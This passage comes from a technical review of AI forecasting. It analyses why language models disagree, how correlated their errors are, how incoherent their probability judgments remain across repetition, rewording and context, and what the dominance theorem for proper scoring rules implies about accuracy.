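| They read the question differently | Both forecasts are about the same event | No, and both may be right |
| One remembers or reasons wrongly | Both draw correct conclusions from their evidence | Only if the evidence exposes the mistake |

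Differences in training data are the hardest to classify as differences in information or in priors. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On that view, training data is more information, and two ideal reasoners that could share all of it should agree. But a language model can't share its training data or reliably identify which parts of it led to a given forecast. In practice, a disagreement caused by training therefore behaves like a difference in priors, and exchanging a few search results may not remove it.

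Aumann notes that people who respect each other may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. There is good reason to suspect language models of such bias. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories, more than missing knowledge, drove disagreement between models and market prices. A document that contradicts the false memory should reduce this disagreement if the model gives the document enough weight.

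An evaluator can separate some of these causes by giving both systems the same documents and the exact rules for settling the question, then asking again. If the gap between their forecasts closes, they probably had different information or read the question differently. A gap that remains after several repetitions suggests a difference in training or reasoning.

### Experiments with shared evidence

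Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. They measured accuracy by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. When each model had different information, the improvement was about as large but could have been due to chance. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

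If the models had gained by pooling facts, groups whose members had different facts should have gained more. But the experiment was a poor test of pooling, because the background information did not measurably improve forecasts even before the discussion.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoDelphi, a system that uses several copies of one model. Every copy receives the same half of the documents, and the system divides the other half among them. The copies then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not probabilities. On two sets of questions, InfoDelphi's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than those of the strongest alternative. The 18% figure is more reliable evidence because Li and colleagues tuned the final adjustment on the questions behind the 13% figure. Most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when every copy read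 all the documents from the start. This makes sense if copies of one model have similar priors, because they would then gain little from discussion unless they had read different documents.

### What disagreement proves before the outcome

A disagreement has a guaranteed cost in accuracy, whatever its cause. Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the forecasts of $M$ systems for one event, $\bar p$ their mean, and $y$ the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Each error splits into two parts, $p_m-y=(p_m-\bar p)+(\bar p-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the systems gives

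$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(p_m-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The systems' average Brier score therefore equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby. The variance doesn't contain $y$, so we can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome.

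Take forecasts of 30% and 70%. Their mean is 50% and their variance is 0.04. If the event happens, the forecasts score 0.49 and 0.09. If it doesn't, the two scores swap. The average is 0.29 in both cases, which is 0.04 worse than the 0.25 that the mean forecast scores. The result does not depend on the mean being 50%:

| Forecasts | Outcome | Average score | Score of the mean forecast | Difference |
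|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | Happens | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 30% and 70% | Does not happen | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 20% and 60% | Happens | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 20% and 60% | Does not happen | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Someone who picks one of the systems at random should therefore expect a worse score than someone who averages their forecasts. The identity also applies to a single model that contradicts itself. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite amount to forecasts of 60% and 40% for the same event. Their variance is 0.01, which is the gain the previous section calculated for making them coherent.

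But we can't tell from the variance which system is wrong. If events of this kind happen 70% of the time, the 70% forecast has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for the mean, and the 30% forecast has an expected score of 0.37. If they happen 30% of the time, the two systems' scores are reversed. If they happen 95% of the time, both forecasts are far too low. If the two systems agree perfectly, the variance is zero, but their shared forecast can still be badly wrong.

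### How much do current models disagree?

Current models often disagree very little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. When the models worked under the same conditions, their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging their forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, on the original scale from 0 to 2. This gain equals the variance of the models' probabilities, summed over the three possible results of a match, so a model's probability for a result was typically about four percentage points from the group's average. Web access improved the models' scores by 0.023, about five times as much as averaging did.

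Aitchison and colleagues studied 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 differed more. They looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but excluding it lowered the group's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The study had few questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

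### Shared errors

Agreement is good evidence only if the systems don't make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues use a simple model to show how shared evidence leads to shared errors. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of each system's error comes from shared evidence and the rest from its own, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$. The correlation between two systems' errors is then

$$r=\frac{s^2\sigma_s^2}{s^2\sigma_s^2+(1-s)^2\sigma_o^2}.$$

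If $s$ is one half and the variances are equal, the correlation $r$ is 0.5. Averaging $M$ such systems reduces the error variance as much as averaging $M/(1+(M-1)r)$ independent ones. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduce it as much as about 1.8 independent systems, and adding more never raises this number above 2.

Errors on yes-or-no forecasts can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated, because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose that half of the events happen and two forecasters give numbers unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%. Their errors would still have a correlation of $0.25/(0.25+0.04)$, or 0.86. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o with older Claude and Gemini models on 568 Metaculus questions, found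 an average error correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise". A better sign of shared error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) has a similar difficulty because it compares models' squared errors on the same events. The average correlation between six models' errors was 0.42 for events before their training cutoff and 0.62 for later ones. Among four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The paper suggests that models make similar cautious forecasts when they don't know what happened, which would mean they agree most about the events they know least about.

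Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because researchers can count how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

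Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between models' average errors on each question, using measures that limit the influence of outliers. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average. Averaging them therefore reduces random variation but leaves the error that the model shares with others. None of these three studies tested forecasts of future events, but their results make it hard to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation.

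### Does a wider spread mean a larger error?

By the identity, a wider spread increases the gap between the average system's score and the score of the mean forecast. It need not make the mean forecast itself worse, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) hypothesizes that human economists' forecasts are less accurate when the economists disagree more, because economic shocks increase both disagreement and error. It adds that moderate disagreement may be healthy.

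*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models rate companies' earnings calls. The models' disagreement about a call was not significantly related to analysts' later forecast errors, or to four measures of disagreement and uncertainty among analysts and investors. This result counts against using disagreement between models as a general measure of uncertainty. But it concerns only analysts' errors, so disagreement may still predict the models' own errors.

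A direct test of whether disagreement predicts error would have to compare questions with similar mean forecasts. Otherwise, disagreement could seem to predict error merely because some questions are more uncertain than others. Forecasts that average 5% can't differ much, and they usually score well because most such events don't happen. Forecasts that average 50% can differ more, and they score worse even when they are perfectly calibrated.

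### How the AIA Forecaster reconciles its forecasts

A system can also investigate disagreements instead of just averaging them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that works in four steps:

1. Ten agents search for news independently, and each gives a probability with its reasoning.
2. A supervising model identifies where they disagree, for example about how often similar events have happened.
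3. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle those points, then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change.
4. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the average.

These are the Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test for AI forecasters:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.118 to 0.120 |
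| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor combines them without searching | 0.1168 |
| Average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, and replaces the average only when confident | 0.1125 |

Averaging produced most of the improvement, and the supervisor added 0.0015. Without new searches, the supervisor did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. Alur and colleagues credit the searches for the better result, which is plausible because the agents are runs of one system and differ mostly in what they found. But only the searching supervisor could fall back on the average when it was unsure, which may explain part of its advantage. Yuan and colleagues also found that seeing the reasons behind forecasts helps a model reconcile them across related questions. When their model saw only the probabilities, the Brier improvement fell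 from 9.3% to 2.7%.

The AIA Forecaster then moves its forecasts further from 50%, for example from 70% to about 81%. This lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than the supervisor produced. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

On a harder set of questions from active prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mixture with about a third of the weight on the system and two-thirds on the market scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system, though less accurate, evidently had some information that the price did not reflect. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of models' errors and those of market prices, which is consistent with this.

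## How much of one model's incoherence survives repetition and rewording?

Some incoherence survives, but how much depends on the model and on what changes between one answer and the next. An evaluator can send the same prompt again, reword it, change the rest of the conversation or test a new version of the model. Researchers call incoherence "persistent" when it survives any one of these tests, although it may not survive the others.

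### An early explanation

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested four models, including GPT-4, on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

Sums with more positive than negative terms came out above zero, and the excess grew with the imbalance. People's answers show the same pattern.

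Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. Someone judging a probability imagines $N$ cases, counts how many contain the event, and then moves the result towards 50% because a small sample is unreliable. If the underlying probability is $\theta$, the average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards 50%. Suppose that $N=10$ and $\beta=1$, and that the underlying probabilities in the sum above are 30%, 20% and 50%. The average answers are then 33.3%, 25% and 50%, so the two parts add up to 58.3% and the whole is only 50%. Asking many times would average out the luck of the imagined cases, but not the pull towards 50%.

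This can't be the full explanation for language models. The pull raises an unlikely event's probability by exactly as much as it lowers its opposite's, so the two still add up to 100% on average. Newer models often fail this negation check. Zhu and Griffiths also acknowledge that their data fit a rival theory equally well, in which people miscount some of the imagined cases. But that theory also predicts that the two probabilities add up to 100% on average.

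### How incoherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the stock, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of one, two or three ranges, 14 events in all. They asked each question in a separate session. The test covered two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, or 100 "stock-days".

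The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.002 corresponds to giving both an event and its opposite a probability of 50.2%, and a profit of 0.199 to giving both about 70%. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking them by arbitrage profit and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

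GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used for the rest of their experiments, was often almost perfectly coherent. Its profit was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and reached 0.01 on only six. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't account for the average.

The model's long-range forecasts did not become steadily less coherent as the horizon lengthened. The average profit was 0.0080 for returns 2 years ahead, 0.0070 for 5 years and 0.0077 for 10 years.

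A forecaster that looks up its own information can be far less coherent. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 with web search answer questions from ForecastBench and a generated opposite of each one. The mean squared difference between 100% and the sum of the two answers was 0.047, so a typical pair missed 100% by about 22 percentage points. That is equivalent to an arbitrage profit of 0.11. Part of the reason may be that the system searched separately for each question, whereas every session in the stock experiment had the same 60 numbers. If the searches found different articles, the two forecasts rested on different evidence, as they would if they came from two systems.

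### Asking the same question again

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. Averaging the answers before calculating the arbitrage profit can't make the profit larger, and should make it much smaller if the contradictions are random. It reduced the profit only modestly, because the model nearly always repeated its answer. The model's incoherence therefore persisted across samples of the same prompt. Andrews and Sarkar did not run this test on the other 14 models.

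Repetition helped more in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Averaging ten runs of their forecaster reduced violations on events and their opposites, and on longer lists of outcomes, by 42%. Violations on nested events, such as winning by 1% and by 5%, fell by 53%. Since averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the random variance, most of the remaining incoherence was probably stable across runs. A forecaster that searches the web has more random variation to average out, because both its search results and its reasoning can differ between runs.

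A model can also give the same answer every time and still be extremely incoherent. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small problems with exact answers, such as the chance that an object belongs to a category given a sensor reading. They read the probabilities directly from three small models, so the same request always gave the same result. One of them, the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B, gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to 180% on average. Jev, the commercial model mentioned earlier, gave answers to identical requests that differed by 1.9 percentage points on average, but the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite missed 100% by 9.3 points.

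### Asking in other words

An error caused by a question's wording recurs whenever that wording is repeated, so repetition can't distinguish it from a contradiction about the events themselves. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) separated the two by asking the same questions in three wordings.

The experiment tests whether a model's direct answer agrees with the answer it would get by splitting the question into cases. This is the expected evidence check again, but with a hidden fact that can have more than two possible states $z$:

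$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

One of the problems concerns a textile plant that may close. Three news sources have reported on it, and the problem gives their past records. The hidden fact is whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct answers are a 25.8% chance that it is careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if it is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. Together they imply a 30.7% chance of closure:

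$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session, then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the other answers. The gap is the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If a model said 40% directly and its other answers implied 30.7%, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

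The size of the gap in one wording doesn't show whether it will persist in others. Suppose one model has gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 in three wordings, and another has a gap of +0.2 in all three. The average size is 0.2 for both, but the first model's gaps cancel out when averaged with their signs, while the second model's average is still +0.2.

To separate these cases, write $r_{ik}$ for the gap on case $i$ in wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ for its average over the three wordings. For $n$ cases, Potash estimates

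$$\text{noise}^2=\frac1n\sum_i\operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}),\qquad \text{persistent}^2=\frac1n\sum_i\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\text{noise}^2}{3}.$$

The first formula measures how much the gap varies between wordings. The second takes the squared average gap and subtracts a third of the noise variance, the amount that remains after averaging three answers. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.

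These are the results for seven models, in log-odds:

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent part | 95% interval for the persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
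| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

The average gap is calculated from one wording of each of 90 problems. The estimates of the noise and the persistent part use a smaller set of cases and give more weight to large gaps, so they can exceed the average. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was almost exactly coherent on most problems but far off on a few.

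Four of the intervals exclude zero, so Potash found persistent incoherence in GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. It was small for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose direct answers differed from its calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average.

### Two models with the same average gap

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 and nearly the same rewording noise, but their persistent parts were 0.11 and 0.28. Potash's formula shows what this would mean for someone who averages the gap over more wordings. With $m$ wordings, the typical gap (the root mean square) is

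$$\sqrt{\text{persistent}^2+\text{noise}^2/m}.$$

| Number of wordings | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

With one wording, the two models look about equally incoherent. Averaging over ten wordings cuts GLM 5.3's typical gap by nearly two-thirds and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by less than half. Further averaging would still help GLM 5.3 but would do little for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

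But the evidence for this contrast is weak. The persistent parts are estimated from only 83 cases from 57 problems, and the two models' intervals overlap from 0.10 to 0.25, so GLM 5.3 could have as much persistent incoherence as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The wordings were also very similar, differing only in whether the question began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". An error caused by something common to all three, such as the order of the facts, would therefore count as persistent. Potash asked each question only once in each wording, so the "rewording noise" includes variation that would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same.

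Chen and Li tested a larger change on the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B by swapping the order of the "yes" and "no" options and the labels attached to them. The amount by which the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite exceeded 100% fell from an average of 80 percentage points to 44. Much of this contradiction therefore came from the format of the question, even though it had persisted through every exact repeat.

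### Where the persistent gaps appear

Persistent gaps in Potash's experiment differed from problem to problem. In every model except GLM 5.3, a bias shared across problems accounted for at most a sixth of the persistent part (in squared terms), so adjusting all of a model's direct answers by the same amount would leave most of it in place. On average, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were somewhat higher than its calculated ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were somewhat lower.

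Gaps were small on the simpler problems that stated every probability. They were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the problem described the reliability of its sources only in words. On those problems, they averaged 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models had gaps of about 0.1 on simpler problems about machine faults that also used words instead of numbers, so vague language alone doesn't explain the large gaps.

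Longer reasoning didn't make the forecasts more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and used the least reasoning, about 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. Other differences between the models could explain this, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The wordings that led to more reasoning did not have smaller gaps.

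### Do larger gaps go with larger errors?

Potash's problems have exact answers, and all seven models tended to be less accurate where they were less coherent. Within each model, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.62 with the error of the direct answer. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on cases with gaps above 0.5 as on cases with gaps of 0.1 or less.

Part of this relationship is mechanical. The gap is the difference between two estimates of the same number, so it can't be larger than their errors combined:

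$$|r|\le|\text{error of the direct answer}|+|\text{error of the calculated answer}|.$$

If the gap is 0.5, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by 0.25 or more, so some correlation would appear even if the two errors were unrelated. For independent, normally distributed errors of equal average size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. Claude Haiku 5.5's correlation of 0.40 is barely higher than that baseline. GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation of 0.62 is well above the baseline, perhaps because harder problems make both answers worse.

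A large gap is still a useful warning to a user, whether or not the relationship is mechanical. But it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Wording and factual questions

Rewording also changes how confident models are about facts. Matta and colleagues created CoherenceBench to test whether a model's confidence in its own answers follows the rules of probability. In the most informative version, they asked a model each question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. For their main model, a version of Qwen with 30 billion parameters, this share differed by an average of 16 percentage points between two wordings of the same question.

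In 31% of cases, the model was also more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone, even though the second step should be easier when the model already has the answer to the first. Some of these violations are probably due to chance, because a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by ten points.

Matta and colleagues argue that sampling error can't explain the incoherence, because the differences between wordings grew by 16% when they increased the number of answers from 4 to 16. But that growth could come from how they measured agreement. The share of answers that match the most common one can't be below 25% with 4 answers but can fall to about 6% with 16, which leaves room for larger differences. CoherenceBench gives good evidence that wording matters, but unlike Potash's design, it doesn't separate stable contradictions from noise.

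### Irrelevant remarks

Changing the rest of the prompt can affect coherence more than changing the question. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user to each prompt, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The note about the gut feeling and one saying that the user felt optimistic had the largest effects, and the worst notes increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

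The gut feeling could do this because the same note accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose the model would otherwise give 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite, and that it moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. Both answers become 52%, and the arbitrage profit is 0.02, ten times the model's usual average.

One could defend these answers because a user's guess is weak evidence, and a model given "70%" for an event in one session and "70%" for its opposite in another has received different evidence. That defence doesn't work for the phone battery or the coffee, which have nothing to do with the stock.

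Relevant information could make the forecasts less coherent too. Naming the company increased the arbitrage profit a little, and adding a news headline about the company increased the profit a lot. Showing the returns of a second stock also made forecasts for the first less coherent.

By contrast, the model became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range. But when they asked it to count the returns itself and then adjust the counts using its judgment, it became much less coherent. Correct counts from one list always obey the rules of probability, so the contradictions must have come from counting mistakes or from adjustments that differed between sessions.

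### Asking related questions together

Most of the incoherence disappears when a model answers related questions in the same conversation. Andrews and Sarkar found almost no incoherence when they asked a single model about 14 events in one query, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* got a similar result with three other models. It used ForecastBench questions about future events to test ten sets of related questions for each of three rules: probabilities must add up to 100%, equivalent descriptions must get the same probability, and an event can't be less likely than another that implies it.

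In separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 3 of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B on only one. The test counts failures without measuring their size, so some contradictions between conversations may have been small. It also doesn't show how many would have appeared if the researchers had asked the same questions again.

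These results suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no related forecasts to apply them to when they see one question at a time. A contradiction can therefore persist across samples and still disappear in a different context, as GPT-OSS-120B's did.

Coherent answers within one conversation aren't necessarily better forecasts, because a model that has just given an event a 60% chance can subtract to get 40% for the event not happening.

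### From one version to the next

Further training can also leave contradictions in place or make them worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training on outcomes made a small Qwen model more coherent overall but less coherent on negation. Chen and Li found a similar difference between two published versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The probabilities of an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by an average of 12 percentage points in the base version, which was trained only to predict text, and by 80 in the chat version, which was trained further.

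The chat version was more consistent across question formats. Chen and Li asked for the probability of the same event twice, once as a question about the event and once as a choice between two options. The answers differed by 21 percentage points for the base version and 11 for the chat version. Part of the increase in negation errors may come from how Chen and Li presented the options, since swapping their order and labels nearly halved the increase. But in both studies, the later version improved on some relations and got worse on the simplest one, so an evaluator can't assume that a new version has kept its predecessor's strengths.

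## What does incoherence prove about accuracy before the outcome is known?

Incoherence proves that a forecaster has made an avoidable error of at least a certain size. There is always a coherent set of forecasts that would score better however the events turn out, and anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. But this minimum error is often tiny compared with the errors that consistency checks can't detect, so the less coherent of two forecasters may well be the more accurate.

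### The dominance theorem

One set of forecasts dominates another if it gets a better total score in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti linked dominance to coherence for squared errors, and Predd and colleagues extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. Their theorem has two parts:

- If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set dominates it.
- If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

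No rival can score at least as well as coherent forecasts in every outcome. If forecasts are coherent, some set of probabilities for the outcomes produces them. Because the scoring rule is proper, someone who believed those probabilities would expect these forecasts to score better than any others. But a rival that scored at least as well in every outcome would also score at least as well on average, which contradicts that expectation.

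The theorem can fail for improper scoring rules, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite then have a total error of 1 whether or not the event happens, and so do forecasts of 50% and 50%. No pair of forecasts can have a lower total error in both cases, because the totals for the two cases always add up to 2.

Predd and colleagues also assume that the total score is the sum of the scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need much weaker assumptions.

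### The proof for squared errors

The proof uses the geometric picture from the first section. A set of forecasts is a point $p$, each possible outcome is a corner $v$ whose coordinates are zeros and ones, and the coherent set $C$ contains all weighted averages of those corners. The forecasts' total squared error is the squared distance $\|p-v\|^2$, which equals the Brier score times the number of events.

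Let $q$ be the point in $C$ that is nearest to $p$. The straight line from $q$ to any corner $v$ lies inside $C$, so moving a fraction $t$ of the way along it can't bring us closer to $p$:

$$\|p-q-t(v-q)\|^2\ge\|p-q\|^2.$$

Expanding the left side and dividing by $t$ gives $2(p-q)\cdot(v-q)\le t\|v-q\|^2$. This holds for every small $t$, so $(p-q)\cdot(v-q)\le 0$. In other words, the lines from $q$ to $p$ and from $q$ to $v$ meet at a right angle or wider. It follows that

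$$\|p-v\|^2=\|p-q\|^2+\|q-v\|^2-2(p-q)\cdot(v-q)\ \ge\ \|p-q\|^2+\|q-v\|^2.$$

Replacing $p$ with $q$ therefore lowers the total squared error by at least $\|p-q\|^2$, the squared distance moved, whichever outcome occurs.

If the forecasts for an event and its complement are 60% and 60%, the nearest coherent pair is 50% and 50%, and the squared distance between the pairs is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. Whether or not the event happens, the original pair has a total squared error of $0.16+0.36=0.52$, and the coherent pair has a total of 0.50, which is 0.02 lower.

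The gain can also exceed the squared distance. In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E can happen only if event F does, but the forecasts are 95% for E and 55% for F. They compare these with forecasts of 60% and 90%. The nearest coherent pair is 75% and 75%, at a squared distance of 0.08. These are the total squared errors:

| What happens | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
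| Both events | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither event | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs score better than the original whatever happens. The nearest pair improves the score by at least 0.08. The pair of 60% and 90% improves it by at least 0.035, but does far better than the nearest pair if F happens alone.

No replacement can guarantee more than the nearest coherent point does. Since $q$ is coherent, it is an average of the corners $v_j$ with some weights $\pi_j$. For any rival forecasts $r$, the average improvement under those weights is

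$$\sum_j\pi_j\left(\|p-v_j\|^2-\|r-v_j\|^2\right)=\|p-q\|^2-\|r-q\|^2\le\|p-q\|^2.$$

In at least one outcome, an improvement is no larger than its average. The squared distance to the coherent set is therefore the largest reduction in total squared error that anyone can guarantee without more information about the events.

Enforcing only some of the rules can't raise the total squared error either, as long as the system moves to the nearest forecasts that satisfy those rules. Dragonevskiy points out that the same argument works for any larger convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members) that includes $C$, such as all forecasts that are only required to obey the negation rule. The argument doesn't directly cover conditional questions, because their rule multiplies probabilities, and the average of two coherent sets of answers can break it.

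### How much accuracy is an arbitrage profit worth?

The linear program from the first section measures the largest change in any one forecast, not the squared distance, but the first bounds the second. If the arbitrage profit on a set of $n$ forecasts is $\ell$, the set can be made coherent by changing each forecast by at most $\ell$, and any coherent revision changes at least one forecast by $\ell$ or more. The guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is therefore between $\ell^2/n$ and $\ell^2$.

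Because the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score depends on the square of the profit, a small profit is almost no evidence about accuracy. For a set of 14 forecasts with a profit of 0.002, the average Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004. For a profit of 0.199, the average for Mistral Small 3.2, it is between 0.003 and 0.04. The best and worst of their 15 models differed by 0.019 in Brier score. Incoherence as severe as Mistral's could account for a difference that large, but GPT-OSS-120B's could not.

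The logarithmic measure of Paleka and colleagues more directly gives the largest guaranteed improvement in total log score, because their bettor earns exactly what the better forecasts would gain in that score. For forecasts of 60% and 60%, the total log loss falls by 0.041, from 1.427 to 1.386, which matches the figure in the first section.

### One forecast can get worse

The guarantee covers the total error for the whole set of forecasts. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite move from 60% each to 50% each and the event happens, the squared error for the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error for its opposite falls from 0.36 to 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast for the event improves and the other gets worse. Someone who cares about only one of the two questions therefore isn't guaranteed a more accurate forecast.

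No method can guarantee a better score on a single question before the outcome is known. A single probability is always coherent by itself, so by the dominance theorem no other probability would score better both if the event happens and if it doesn't. This matters when an evaluator adds linked questions only to test a model and then scores the original question alone.

In an example of nested events from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the correction makes it 5 points too high. Even then, the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because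 the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

We can tell from the numbers alone that 40% and 50% can't both be right, but not which one rests on better evidence. That is why Yuan and colleagues' system also reads the reasons behind the forecasts.

### Visible and hidden errors

True probabilities are coherent, so the inequality from the proof also holds for them. By a true probability, we can mean the one that an ideal forecaster with the same information would give. If $\tau$ is the set of true probabilities, then

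$$\|p-\tau\|^2\ge\|p-q\|^2+\|q-\tau\|^2.$$

We can calculate the first term on the right from the forecasts, but not the second, because it depends on where in the coherent set the truth lies.

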